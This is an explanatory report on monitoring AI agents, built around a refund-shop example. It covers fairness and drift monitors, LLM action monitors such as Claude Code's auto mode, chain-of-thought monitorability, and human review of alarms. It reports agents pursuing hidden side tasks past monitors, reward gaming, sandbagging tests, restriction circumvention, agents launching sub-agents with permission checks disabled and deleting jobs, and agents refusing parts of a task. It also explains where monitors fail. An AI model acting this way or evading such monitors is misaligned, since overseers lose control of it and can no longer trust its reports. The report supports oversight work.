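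Henzinger and colleagues' guarantees depend on the probabilities behind the decisions staying the same. Hidden information makes monitoring much harder. In a simulated bank, a monitor that could not observe applicants' credit scores would have needed about a trillion observations to narrow the margin on the difference in approval rates to ten percentage points. Monitors that receive all the relevant information need far fewer observations, but the researchers tested those only in simulations too.

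Later work deals with systems that change. Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can predict long-run fairness without an assumption about how the system will change. For example, an agent could treat both groups equally for a year and then start refusing every claim from one of them. Past fairness is easier to check. If the shop knew the correct decision on every claim from last week, it could check R3 for that week by counting.

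In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) use the betting approach to audit fairness continuously, even when the model or the population changes. Their method also lets auditors sample some groups more often than others. They tested it on three standard datasets.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tests whether a difference stays within a stated tolerance, such as R3's two points, while trying to use as few queries as possible. The auditor reveals cases from a fixed collection one at a time. An auditor with access to the model's scores can use them along with its yes-or-no decisions, but a test based on scores checks only a proxy for the requirement. If the agent refuses every claim below a cut-off, groups with the same average score could still have different refusal rates.

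### Comparing similar customers

An agent can meet R3 and still treat two nearly identical customers differently. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor designed to help an overseer find violations of individual fairness.

The organisation first has to define how to measure the distance between two people's data, how to measure the distance between two outcomes, and how far apart the outcomes may be for a given distance between the people. The monitor then takes a real person's data *i* and searches for an invented counterpart *s* that gives the lowest fairness score:

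F(*i*, *s*) = f(d<sub>in</sub>(*i*, *s*)) − d<sub>out</sub>(P(*i*), P(*s*))

Here P is the system, d<sub>in</sub> and d<sub>out</sub> are the two distances, and f gives the largest permitted difference in outcomes. Suppose the shop's agent scores each claim from 0 to 100, and two claims are so similar that their scores may differ by at most 5. If the agent gives them 40 and 70, the fairness score is 5 − 30 = −25. The monitor divides this by the limit of 5 to get −5, which means the difference is six times the limit.

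Biewer and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented university employee who oversees an AI system that scores 4,096 applicants for a PhD programme. The monitor flags three of them. One, Alexa, has a score so low that the university would reject her. The monitor compares her with a counterpart who differs only in having attended the university ranked just below hers, yet receives a much higher score. The employee learns that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, unlike those at the other university, which points to possible racial discrimination. The employee also finds that another applicant has a higher score than his record deserves. In each case, a person has to judge whether the counterpart is plausible and whether there is a good reason for the difference in scores.

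A negative score proves that the system violates the organisation's definition of fairness. The search may end before it finds a violation, so Biewer and colleagues warn that an interface should not present a positive score as proof of fairness. Their guarantee assumes that the system always gives the same output for the same input. A language model may not, so the shop would have to repeat both claims several times to check whether the difference was due to chance. The researchers call their case a toy example and had not yet tested whether the monitor helps real overseers.

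*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) later introduced Clemont, which compares real decisions with one another. When a new decision differs from an earlier one on a similar case, Clemont raises an alarm and shows people all the conflicting cases. It took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision, even for models with more than 350 million parameters. Models trained to treat similar inputs alike still produced a considerable number of violations.

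| Monitor | What it computes | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group fairness, Henzinger and colleagues | An interval for the difference between groups | Decision probabilities stay the same | The interval contains the true difference with a chosen probability |
| Individual fairness, Biewer and colleagues | The lowest fairness score found for a person | The system is repeatable and accepts invented cases | A negative score is a real violation of the chosen definition |
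| Individual fairness, Gupta and colleagues | Earlier decisions that conflict with the new one | The chosen distances reflect relevant similarities | Conflicts between recorded decisions, but no conclusion about cases that never occurred |

Clemont needs no invented customers, but it can reveal unfair treatment only if a similar customer has already made a claim. The shop could use it on all decisions and run the more demanding search on refusals that customers dispute. Both methods depend on how the shop defines similarity. If it treats a difference in postcode as relevant, both may miss that the agent refuses claims from poorer districts.

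### When correct answers arrive late or never

The shop may wait a week for a courier's receipt, and some disputes have no clear answer. Meanwhile, it can watch for signs that errors may have become more common:

- The mix of claims changes. For example, electronics rise from 10% of claims to 25%.
- The model becomes less certain, or several versions of it disagree more often.
- A claim is unlike anything in the training data, such as one written in a new language.
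- The agent is working outside its stated operating conditions, for example while the tracking service is down.

None of these indirect checks shows that a decision is wrong. Okunola notes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that indirect monitoring can miss changes that matter to patients, while direct monitoring needs correct answers to compare against, which a hospital may not have.

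Researchers call a change in the data "drift". A common measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into bins and compares the share of recent cases in each bin with the share of older cases. For a shop, the values could be the amounts that customers claim. Many companies raise an alarm when the PSI exceeds 0.2.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested how often drift detectors raise alarms when nothing has changed. Singh drew 30 daily batches at random from the same public dataset of census records, so every alarm was false. The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm.

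| Cases per day | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two distributions. PSI fails on small batches because of random variation. With ten bins and *n* recent cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/*n*, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. Singh's monitor also checked 14 variables, and any one of them could trigger an alarm.

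Another method in the study, maximum mean discrepancy, rarely raised a false alarm but was of little use because it detected almost none of the changes that Singh introduced. Singh concludes that stricter thresholds for testing many variables reduce false alarms, but three detectors raised the same number of false alarms with and without them.

A CUSUM chart can detect changes that build up slowly and are too small to stand out on any one day. It adds up deviations from the normal level and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several uses of such charts for medical AI, but only a few reports of monitoring systems in operation. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, 2025) applies similar control methods to large datasets whose correct answers arrive late, but tests them only in simulations.

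### How well the signals predict errors

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on three datasets where a model's accuracy was known to have fallen. Two contained medical data from different hospitals, one for predicting heart disease and the other for detecting cancer in images of tissue. The third contained new photographs of objects that resembled the original training images. Each method was set to allow false alarms in 10% of samples without a shift. The table shows how often each method detected the fall in accuracy from 50 new cases, without being given the correct answers.

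| Signal | Heart disease | Object photographs | Cancer images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier can tell new inputs from old ones | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Inputs are far from the training data | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Several trained models are uncertain | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Specially trained models disagree with the original (Detectron) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Plausible variants of the model disagree with it (D3M) | 69% | 74% | 99% |

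The two methods that used only inputs almost always missed the loss of accuracy on photographs. The methods based on uncertainty or disagreement were more consistent. Nguyen and colleagues' D3M needs no training data once the model is in use, but its results varied widely between runs on the heart disease data.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on real hospital records, using a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. They trained the model on records from before 2018 and tested it on later half-year periods. The patient data changed over time, but the model's performance hardly fell, so any alarm would have been false. With the allowed false alarm rate set to 5%, D3M raised few alarms, while other methods raised more. In another test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients. Performance fell clearly, and all the methods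 detected it.

The evidence is realistic, but nobody used the alarms in patient care. D3M also requires developers to build the model with a special final layer, so the shop could not add D3M to a language model it accesses through another company's service. The shop could instead count how often a second model disagrees with the agent, but it would first have to test how well disagreement predicts errors on the shop's own claims.

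The shop can use the audit sample to run this test. Suppose the signal flags 5% of claims, and employees find errors in 6% of the flagged claims and 0.8% of the others. A flagged claim is then more than seven times as likely to be wrong. But unflagged claims are so much more common that they still contain about 72% of all errors. The signal can help the shop choose extra claims to investigate, but it can't replace random audits.

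Some errors occur without any shift in the data. If the shop extends its return period from 14 days to 30 but forgets to update the agent, the agent will confidently refuse valid claims that look just like earlier ones. Conversely, a rise in toy returns after Christmas may trigger a drift alarm even though the agent decides them as well as any others. Employees have to investigate recent claims to tell these cases apart, and finding the source of a drop in accuracy is a separate task.

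### Checking the stated operating conditions

When an organisation approves a system for particular conditions, it can check directly whether those conditions hold. In the hospital experiment, a rule limiting the model to patients aged 18 to 52 would flag every older patient immediately, without needing 50 cases or a statistical test. The model might still be right about many of those patients, but nobody would have shown that it was reliable for them.

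The shop could check each claim like this:

| Condition for using the agent | What the monitor checks | What could make the check misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is for clothing and under €200 | Product category and amount in the order record | A seller has entered the wrong category |
| The message is in a language the shop has tested | The result of a language detector | The message mixes two languages |
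| The courier's tracking service works | The age of its latest update, as well as whether it responds | The service responds with old data |
| The agent uses the approved model and refund policy | Version numbers in the log | Someone changes the policy without changing its number |

If a claim fails a check, the agent should hand it to an employee. Gaube and colleagues note that the person must understand the situation well enough to take over safely, so the employee needs the full claim and the reason for the handover.

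The shop should also track how many claims fall outside the conditions. If the share rises from 2% to 30%, the agent may still handle the other claims correctly, but employees will have far more work, and the original decision to release the agent may no longer make sense. The shop also still needs to audit claims inside the conditions, because the conditions cover only the dangers that somebody thought of.

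## Using AI models to monitor what agents write and do

A customer asks the refund shop whether they can return headphones they have opened. The headphones are faulty, so the shop's policy allows it, but the agent replies that the shop never takes back opened electronics, and the customer gives up. The monitors for R1, R2 and R3 would not detect this mistake, because the agent made no payment and the customer filed no claim that could appear in the week's audit sample.

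To detect it, a monitor has to compare what the reply means with the policy and the order. Requirements such as "do not mislead the customer" and "stay within the task" need this kind of monitor, because an agent can break them in too many ways to list, and the same action may be right in one conversation and wrong in another. For example, deleting a file is fine if the user asked for it. When a formal rule can express the requirement, checking the rule takes less computation and is more predictable. When no rule can, a second language model can read the trace. AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use such monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

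Agents often ignore evidence of a mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend independent judges that read the unused evidence. A language model annotated the traces, so the figures depend on its reading of them.

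### Setting up the monitor

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users by default for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, in which a monitor handles most approvals instead of the user. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several subscription plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

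The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text, because the agent might argue that the user had implicitly agreed to something. Anthropic also removes the tool results, because a web page or file may contain instructions that an attacker has planted. As a result, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

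The refund shop would need to give its monitor different material. To judge whether a reply is misleading, the monitor needs the conversation, the order record and the policy in force that day. Without the policy, it could judge only whether the reply sounds honest.

The monitor also needs a written standard. Anthropic's default has more than twenty rules about what to block, plus exceptions and instructions for deciding what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" (separate versions of the code) does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. The shop's standard could require the monitor to flag a reply if a reasonable customer would come away with a false belief about their rights or the reason for a decision. The standard should also include examples of replies that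 are blunt or unwelcome but true.

METR's monitors output a number from 0 to 1 for the probability that someone should look at the run. METR sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs. For one pair of monitor and agent, this threshold was 0.12, so the number is not a literal probability and 0.5 would have been a poor guess for the threshold. At the shop, a 5% false alarm rate would mean about 500 false alarms a day, so the shop would have to choose a higher threshold and miss more runs that need a look.

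Anthropic's monitor uses two stages to decide whether to allow or block an action. A fast first stage leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage examines the same material and reasons in writing before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents, the second stage reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had allowed, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

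Finally, the organisation decides when a person takes over. Claude Code tells the agent why the monitor blocked an action and lets it look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user decides how to proceed. The shop could instead hold each flagged reply and show an employee the conversation, the doubtful sentence and the relevant part of the policy.

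### With and without the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A monitor can read the chain of thought as well as the actions.

METR tested how much it helps monitors to see an agent's reasoning. Each agent received a software task and an unrelated side task that it was supposed to complete without attracting attention. The monitor knew only about the main task. When GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it in 52% of runs on average without seeing its reasoning and in 80% when they could see it. The article's opening summary gives a gain of more than 50 points, which does not match these figures. Reasoning made less difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and the monitors caught it very often even without them. The study used only six main tasks and nine side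 tasks, and most agents made little effort to hide what they were doing, so the percentages may not apply to other settings.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that monitors did much worse when they could not read the reasoning. It studied models that run the same internal layers repeatedly before writing each word. The prompt included a cue that could influence the answer. In several examples from a small model, the reasoning linked the answer to the cue, but the final answer left this out, even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation. A shop that stored only the agent's replies to customers would lose this kind of evidence.

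Anthropic found the opposite with Claude Code, where adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the monitor worse at catching actions that went too far. The results may differ because the two experiments involved different failures. METR's agents had a purpose hidden from the monitor, and their reasoning often revealed it. An overeager programming agent has no hidden purpose, and its text mostly explains why the action seemed sensible, which may lead the monitor to approve it. Anthropic also suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to judge. An organisation can use both kinds of evidence by running two separate monitors, so that the agent's explanations cannot influence the one that judges its actions.

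A monitor may also succeed without using the reasoning it reads. Suppose the shop's agent often misleads customers about opened electronics but rarely about anything else. A monitor could then do well by flagging that topic, without interpreting the replies. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) therefore compares a monitor that reads the reasoning with one that sees only the prompt. It also distinguishes an ideal monitor, which has perfect knowledge of the system, from a practical one. If a practical monitor fails, the reasoning may lack the necessary information, or the monitor may have failed to extract it.

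### Measuring how informative the reasoning is

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of monitorability, which is whether a monitor can use an agent's reasoning to predict something about its behaviour. The paper distinguishes this from faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning reflects everything the model computed. A model doing long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation.

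*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applied six of OpenAI's evaluations to 12 models. They are of three kinds:

- In an intervention test, researchers add an influence to the prompt, such as a hint towards a particular answer. The monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the hint affected the answer.
- In a process test, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, such as the theorems it used in a proof.
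- In an outcome test, the monitor has to predict a property of the answer, for instance whether the model will claim to have finished a task for which it lacked the information.

In its basic form, the score, called g-mean², is the share of true cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of true cases and doesn't flag 80% of the others scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it flags all the harmless cases too.

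Intervention tests need a further step, because a model may give the suggested answer for other reasons. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be how often it gives that answer without the hint and *p*<sub>1</sub> how often it does so with the hint. The effect of the hint is

TE = *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>

If the hint raises the rate at which the model gives the suggested answer from 10% to 60%, the effect is 50 points, and the hint accounts for roughly 83% (50/60) of the suggested answers. A monitor should not be expected to trace the remaining 17% to the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that this approach does not count hints that change the model's reasoning but not its answer.

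The researchers estimate each rate from 30 responses, so a hint with no effect will often appear to have one. This misled OpenAI in a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run because the intervention had lost most of its effect and the score reflected mainly noise. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the responses to decide whether the effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. They report no result if fewer than 10% of the problems show a real effect.

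Other developers have begun to use these tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, includes them and finds that Beam matches GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tasks.

### How training can make reasoning less informative

If a developer rewards a model whenever a monitor finds nothing wrong in its reasoning, the model could earn the reward by behaving better or by no longer writing down what it is doing. The developer could not tell which from the monitor's score. OpenAI therefore aims to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning. Anthropic tries not to train on the reasoning at all, but found in spring 2026 that configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to do so. It has since added technical safeguards. When Anthropic later added a monitor for escape attempts to its training environments, it adapted the monitor to avoid encouraging models to evade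 it.

During training in February, an Anthropic model gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The case shows that a reward can change what a model writes without achieving its purpose. It is only an analogy for hidden reasoning, because Anthropic does not describe the behaviour that way.

Training does not always make a model's reasoning less informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents better monitorability as a by-product of reinforcement learning with verifiable answers. An apparent decline in monitorability may also be a measurement error, as OpenAI's sandbagging test shows.

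The shop can use alarms from a reasoning monitor to find and repair faults, but it should not use the monitor's score as a training reward. Repeatedly choosing the version of the agent that raises the fewest alarms would apply the same pressure as that reward, in a weaker form.

### Two views of readable reasoning

OpenAI considers models' reasoning generally easy to read and monitor today, but warns that this may not last. For example, agents could learn to reshape their reasoning when they know someone is monitoring it. OpenAI monitors the reasoning of both models in training and agents working inside the company.

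*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that when a model cannot carry out a harmful action without reasoning about it, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning can succeed only if the incriminating steps appear there in readable form. The paper proposes testing whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, to give early warning if it becomes harder to monitor. The test does not show whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, and it does not cover models that write their reasoning to manipulate the result.

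Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at covert misbehaviour, partly because they did poorly when tested on reasoning without writing it down. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now, but notes that a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise the tests. He also asks what happens when nobody monitors the written reasoning, or when a model can infer that nobody does.

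The disagreement depends partly on which behaviour the monitor is looking for. An agent can mislead a customer without writing out a plan, so harmless-looking reasoning offers little reassurance. A fraud that takes forty steps and several accounts would be harder to carry out without notes, so harmless-looking reasoning is more reassuring there. In either case, the shop should investigate any problem the reasoning reveals, but should not treat harmless-looking reasoning as proof that the agent behaved well.

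### Checking the monitor against human labels

To find out how good its monitor is, the shop needs conversations for which it knows the right answer. Two employees could each label the same several hundred without seeing the monitor's results, then discuss the ones they disagree about. The set must include conversations the monitor did not flag, or the shop will learn about false alarms but not misses. Dantas and colleagues count using a model as judge without such known answers as one reason to rate a study at high risk of bias.

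The choice of cases has a large effect on the result, as several tests of Claude Code's monitor show.

| Cases | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went too far | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 142 unauthorised actions in deliberately ambiguous situations | 81% |

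The first two results come from Anthropic's original description of the monitor. The next two come from Anthropic's announcement of the new default, which also reports that paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the planted commands. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the last test, which placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Claude Opus judged the actions and people verified its judgments. Some of the misses were actions Claude Code allows without running the monitor, such as edits inside the project folder. Among the types of action the monitor does examine, it still missed 70.3%.

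The tests used different versions of the monitor, so their results can't be ranked against each other. The 17% is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The shop should draw most of its cases from its own conversations and report results on difficult, invented cases separately.

The developer should also hold back some cases for testing. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, which Anthropic used to improve its monitor. Apollo then tested the improved monitor on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. If Apollo had reused the first set, nobody could have told whether the monitor had improved in general or only on those attacks.

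Reading the cases a monitor missed can show what to fix. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In a similar case from METR, GPT-4o detected that an agent was running a program that searches for security weaknesses, but treated this as part of the task. Better instructions may not be enough to fix this, as Anthropic tried several and found none whose benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

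### Why several monitors can miss the same case

Suppose each of two monitors misses 20 of 100 known violations. If their misses are independent, about 4 violations will escape both. If both miss the same 15, the second monitor catches only 5 of the 20 that the first missed, far fewer than its 80% detection rate suggests.

Monitors built on similar models may have learned from similar text and so may make similar misjudgments. In one of METR's runs, every monitor gave a low suspicion score to an agent that had completed its side task. GPT-5 monitors at two levels of reasoning effort both passed a different run, which METR thinks a person would probably have found suspicious. These two runs show that monitors can miss the same thing, but not how often this happens. Different models do not always make the same mistakes. In the comparison described earlier, the mistakes of three leading model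 judges overlapped by only about 16% to 21%.

Monitors that read the same material also share blind spots, even if the models come from different companies. If neither of the shop's monitors has access to the order record, neither can detect that the agent has given a customer the wrong delivery date.

The way an organisation combines its monitors also affects how many violations they miss and how many false alarms they raise. Claude Code's second stage examines only what the first stage flags, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch violations that the first stage missed. To miss fewer violations, the shop would have to send an employee every conversation that either monitor flags, which produces more false alarms. Before paying for a second monitor, it should run both on its labelled violations and count how many neither flags.

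### What laboratories report about their own agents

Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor its employees' use of Claude after the fact. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises how much of this traffic the monitors read.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
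| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Researchers review about 50 agent runs a week by hand, after a further filter for false alarms. To judge how useful these alerts are, an outsider would also need to know what share the researchers confirm.

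Sampling 0.2% of calls can reveal common behaviour but will usually miss a single incident. If a problem is visible in ten calls, the monitor has only about a 2% chance of reading any of them. In late August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that such monitoring found that fewer than one output in 10,000 circumvented a restriction and fewer than one in 500,000 was clearly dishonest. These rates exclude any cases the monitors missed. The monitors found no deliberate underperformance or long-term strategic deception.

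Monitors that check actions beforehand have also prevented damage inside the company. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and to delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

Other problems were found in other ways, sometimes much later. In one case, agents refused parts of a task, and according to a news report on Webull, nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. Anthropic found the intrusions it disclosed in July through a review begun on 23 July, but the earliest dated from April.

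For its later search of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again, which was a useful but very small test.

The commentary on the risk report describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and old instructions caused it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic discovered these agents because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no record.

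A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, outside contractors who rated Claude's answers used it without the usual automatic blocks on dangerous biology. The setting that switched off the blocks also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so there were no alerts across about 133 million exchanges. A later review of the stored transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse. To catch such a failure, the refund shop can send its monitor a test conversation every day that should be flagged, and treat a missing alarm as a fault.

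## Handling alarms, and what human reviewers notice

When a monitor flags one of the refund agent's decisions, an employee has to examine the claim and decide whether the agent was wrong. The alarm prevents harm only if the employee recognises the error. The European Union's data protection supervisor warns that merely adding a person to a decision process is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes (EDPS, 2025). The shop therefore has to know how many errors its monitor flags and how many of those its employees recognise.

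### Sensitivity and threshold

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to oversight. Psychologists use this theory to study how people tell a signal from noise. At the shop, the signal is a wrong decision by the agent, and there are four possible results:

| | The agent's decision is wrong | The agent's decision is correct |
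|---|---|---|
| The observer reports an error | Hit | False alarm |
| The observer reports nothing | Miss | Correct rejection |

Sensitivity is how well an observer, whether a monitor or a person, can tell wrong decisions from correct ones. Response bias is how readily the observer reports an error, given the same evidence. An observer with a low threshold reports an error on slight suspicion, and so catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

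*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formulas for people who check AI-assisted work. With a hit rate H and a false alarm rate FA, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines sensitivity *d*′ and threshold *c* as

*d*′ = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(H) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(FA)

*c* = −½ [Φ<sup>−1</sup>(H) + Φ<sup>−1</sup>(FA)]

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 5% becomes −1.64. Suppose the shop's monitor has two settings. The first catches 90% of wrong decisions and flags 5% of correct ones, while the second catches 70% and flags 1%. Sensitivity is almost the same at both settings, 2.93 and 2.85, but the threshold rises from 0.18 to 0.90. The monitor is therefore about equally good at telling wrong decisions from correct ones at either setting, but it needs more evidence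 to raise an alarm at the second.

The same distinction matters when the shop trains its employees. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models acting as overseers, points out that an overseer's accuracy can change because it has become better at telling errors from correct decisions or because it has become more suspicious. If employees catch more errors after a course but also overturn more correct decisions, the course may only have made them more suspicious.

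Unfairness is harder to treat this way because people disagree about what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues argue that an organisation must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can measure how well overseers detect violations of it. Suppose the agent refuses a valid claim from a customer in group B and would have refused the same claim from someone in group A. The agent has treated similar customers alike, but the refusal may still contribute to a violation of R3 if such claims are more common in group B. An employee needs to know which standard to apply.

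### From alarms to corrected errors

All the rates in this example are assumptions. Suppose 100 of the agent's 10,000 daily decisions are wrong, which is R2's limit of 1%. At the lower threshold, the monitor flags 90 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 correct decisions. Employees have 585 alarms to review, and only 15% of them are real errors. At four minutes each, the reviews take 39 hours of staff time a day. If employees recognise 40% of the flagged errors, they catch 36 of the 100.

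| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
| Correct decisions flagged | 495 (5%) | 99 (1%) |
| Alarms a day | 585 | 169 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 41% |
| Review time at four minutes each | 39 hours | 11 hours |
| Share of real alarms that employees recognise | 40% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 36 | 42 |

At the higher threshold, the monitor misses 20 more errors, yet the shop catches six more and saves 28 hours of work. This assumes that employees recognise a larger share of the real alarms when fewer alarms are false. If they still recognised 40%, they would catch 28 errors. The shop catches more errors at the higher threshold only if employees recognise more than about 51% of the real alarms, so it should measure their performance at both settings before choosing one.

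A shortage of staff makes a low threshold less attractive. Suppose two employees each spend six hours a day reviewing alarms and can get through 180 together. At the lower threshold, they leave 405 alarms unread. If they pick alarms at random, they see about 28 real ones and catch 11 errors. At the higher threshold, they can read every alarm and catch 28 errors, even if they recognise only 40% of the real ones. A shop that keeps the lower threshold should have employees start with the claims the monitor scores as most suspicious. It should also decide in advance whether the agent pays, refuses or holds flagged claims that nobody has time to review.

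Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can also introduce errors. Suppose the shop's employees wrongly overturn 5% of the correct decisions they review. They would add about 25 errors a day at the lower threshold and 5 at the higher one. After review, the shop would have 89 wrong decisions at the lower threshold and 63 at the higher one.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each result costs. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the formula is

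β* = [Pr(correct) / Pr(wrong)] × [(V<sub>CR</sub> + C<sub>FA</sub>) / (V<sub>H</sub> + C<sub>M</sub>)]

V<sub>CR</sub> and V<sub>H</sub> are the values of a correct rejection and a hit, and C<sub>FA</sub> and C<sub>M</sub> are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The monitor should flag a decision if the evidence is at least β* times as likely when the decision is wrong as when it is correct.

At the shop, correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. Suppose a false alarm costs €2 more than a correct rejection, and catching an error is worth €50 more than missing it. Then β* is 99 × 2/50, or about 4. This assumes employees recognise every error the monitor flags. If they recognise only 40%, flagging an error is worth €20 on average, and β* rises to about 10. Poor human detection is therefore a reason to raise fewer alarms, because each alarm takes the same time but prevents less harm.

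The monitor misses 10 of the 100 errors at the lower setting and 30 at the higher one, so the shop still needs its random audits.

### An experiment with silent defects

The 40% and 60% in the example are invented, but researchers have measured how many errors people notice in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with an AI agent. The participants were 19 to 35 years old and had at least a basic knowledge of Python.

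The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed the supplied checks, and one with a silent defect, an error the checks did not reveal. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in each program, they could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded than when they failed (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second), so the shop could not find its employees' mistakes by asking how sure they were.

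Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 for defects participants caught and 3.49 for defects they missed. But they were useful mainly for comparing one person's work on different tasks, because someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where each attempt to find a defect failed. In one task, the program had to add up gym members' charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a total of zero. The participant then had to recognise what the wrong total meant and correct the program.

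| What the participant did | Number of defects | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required test | 65 of 71 | In 6 cases, the participant relied on the required test alone |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | In 23 cases, the checks stayed general, such as rerunning the supplied example |
| Obtained evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | In 5 cases, the participant examined a different risk |
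| Recognised the defect | 30 | In 5 cases, the participant did not understand the evidence |
| Resolved the defect | 26 | In 4 cases, the correction failed |

Participants resolved two more defects without a targeted test, which brings the total to 28.

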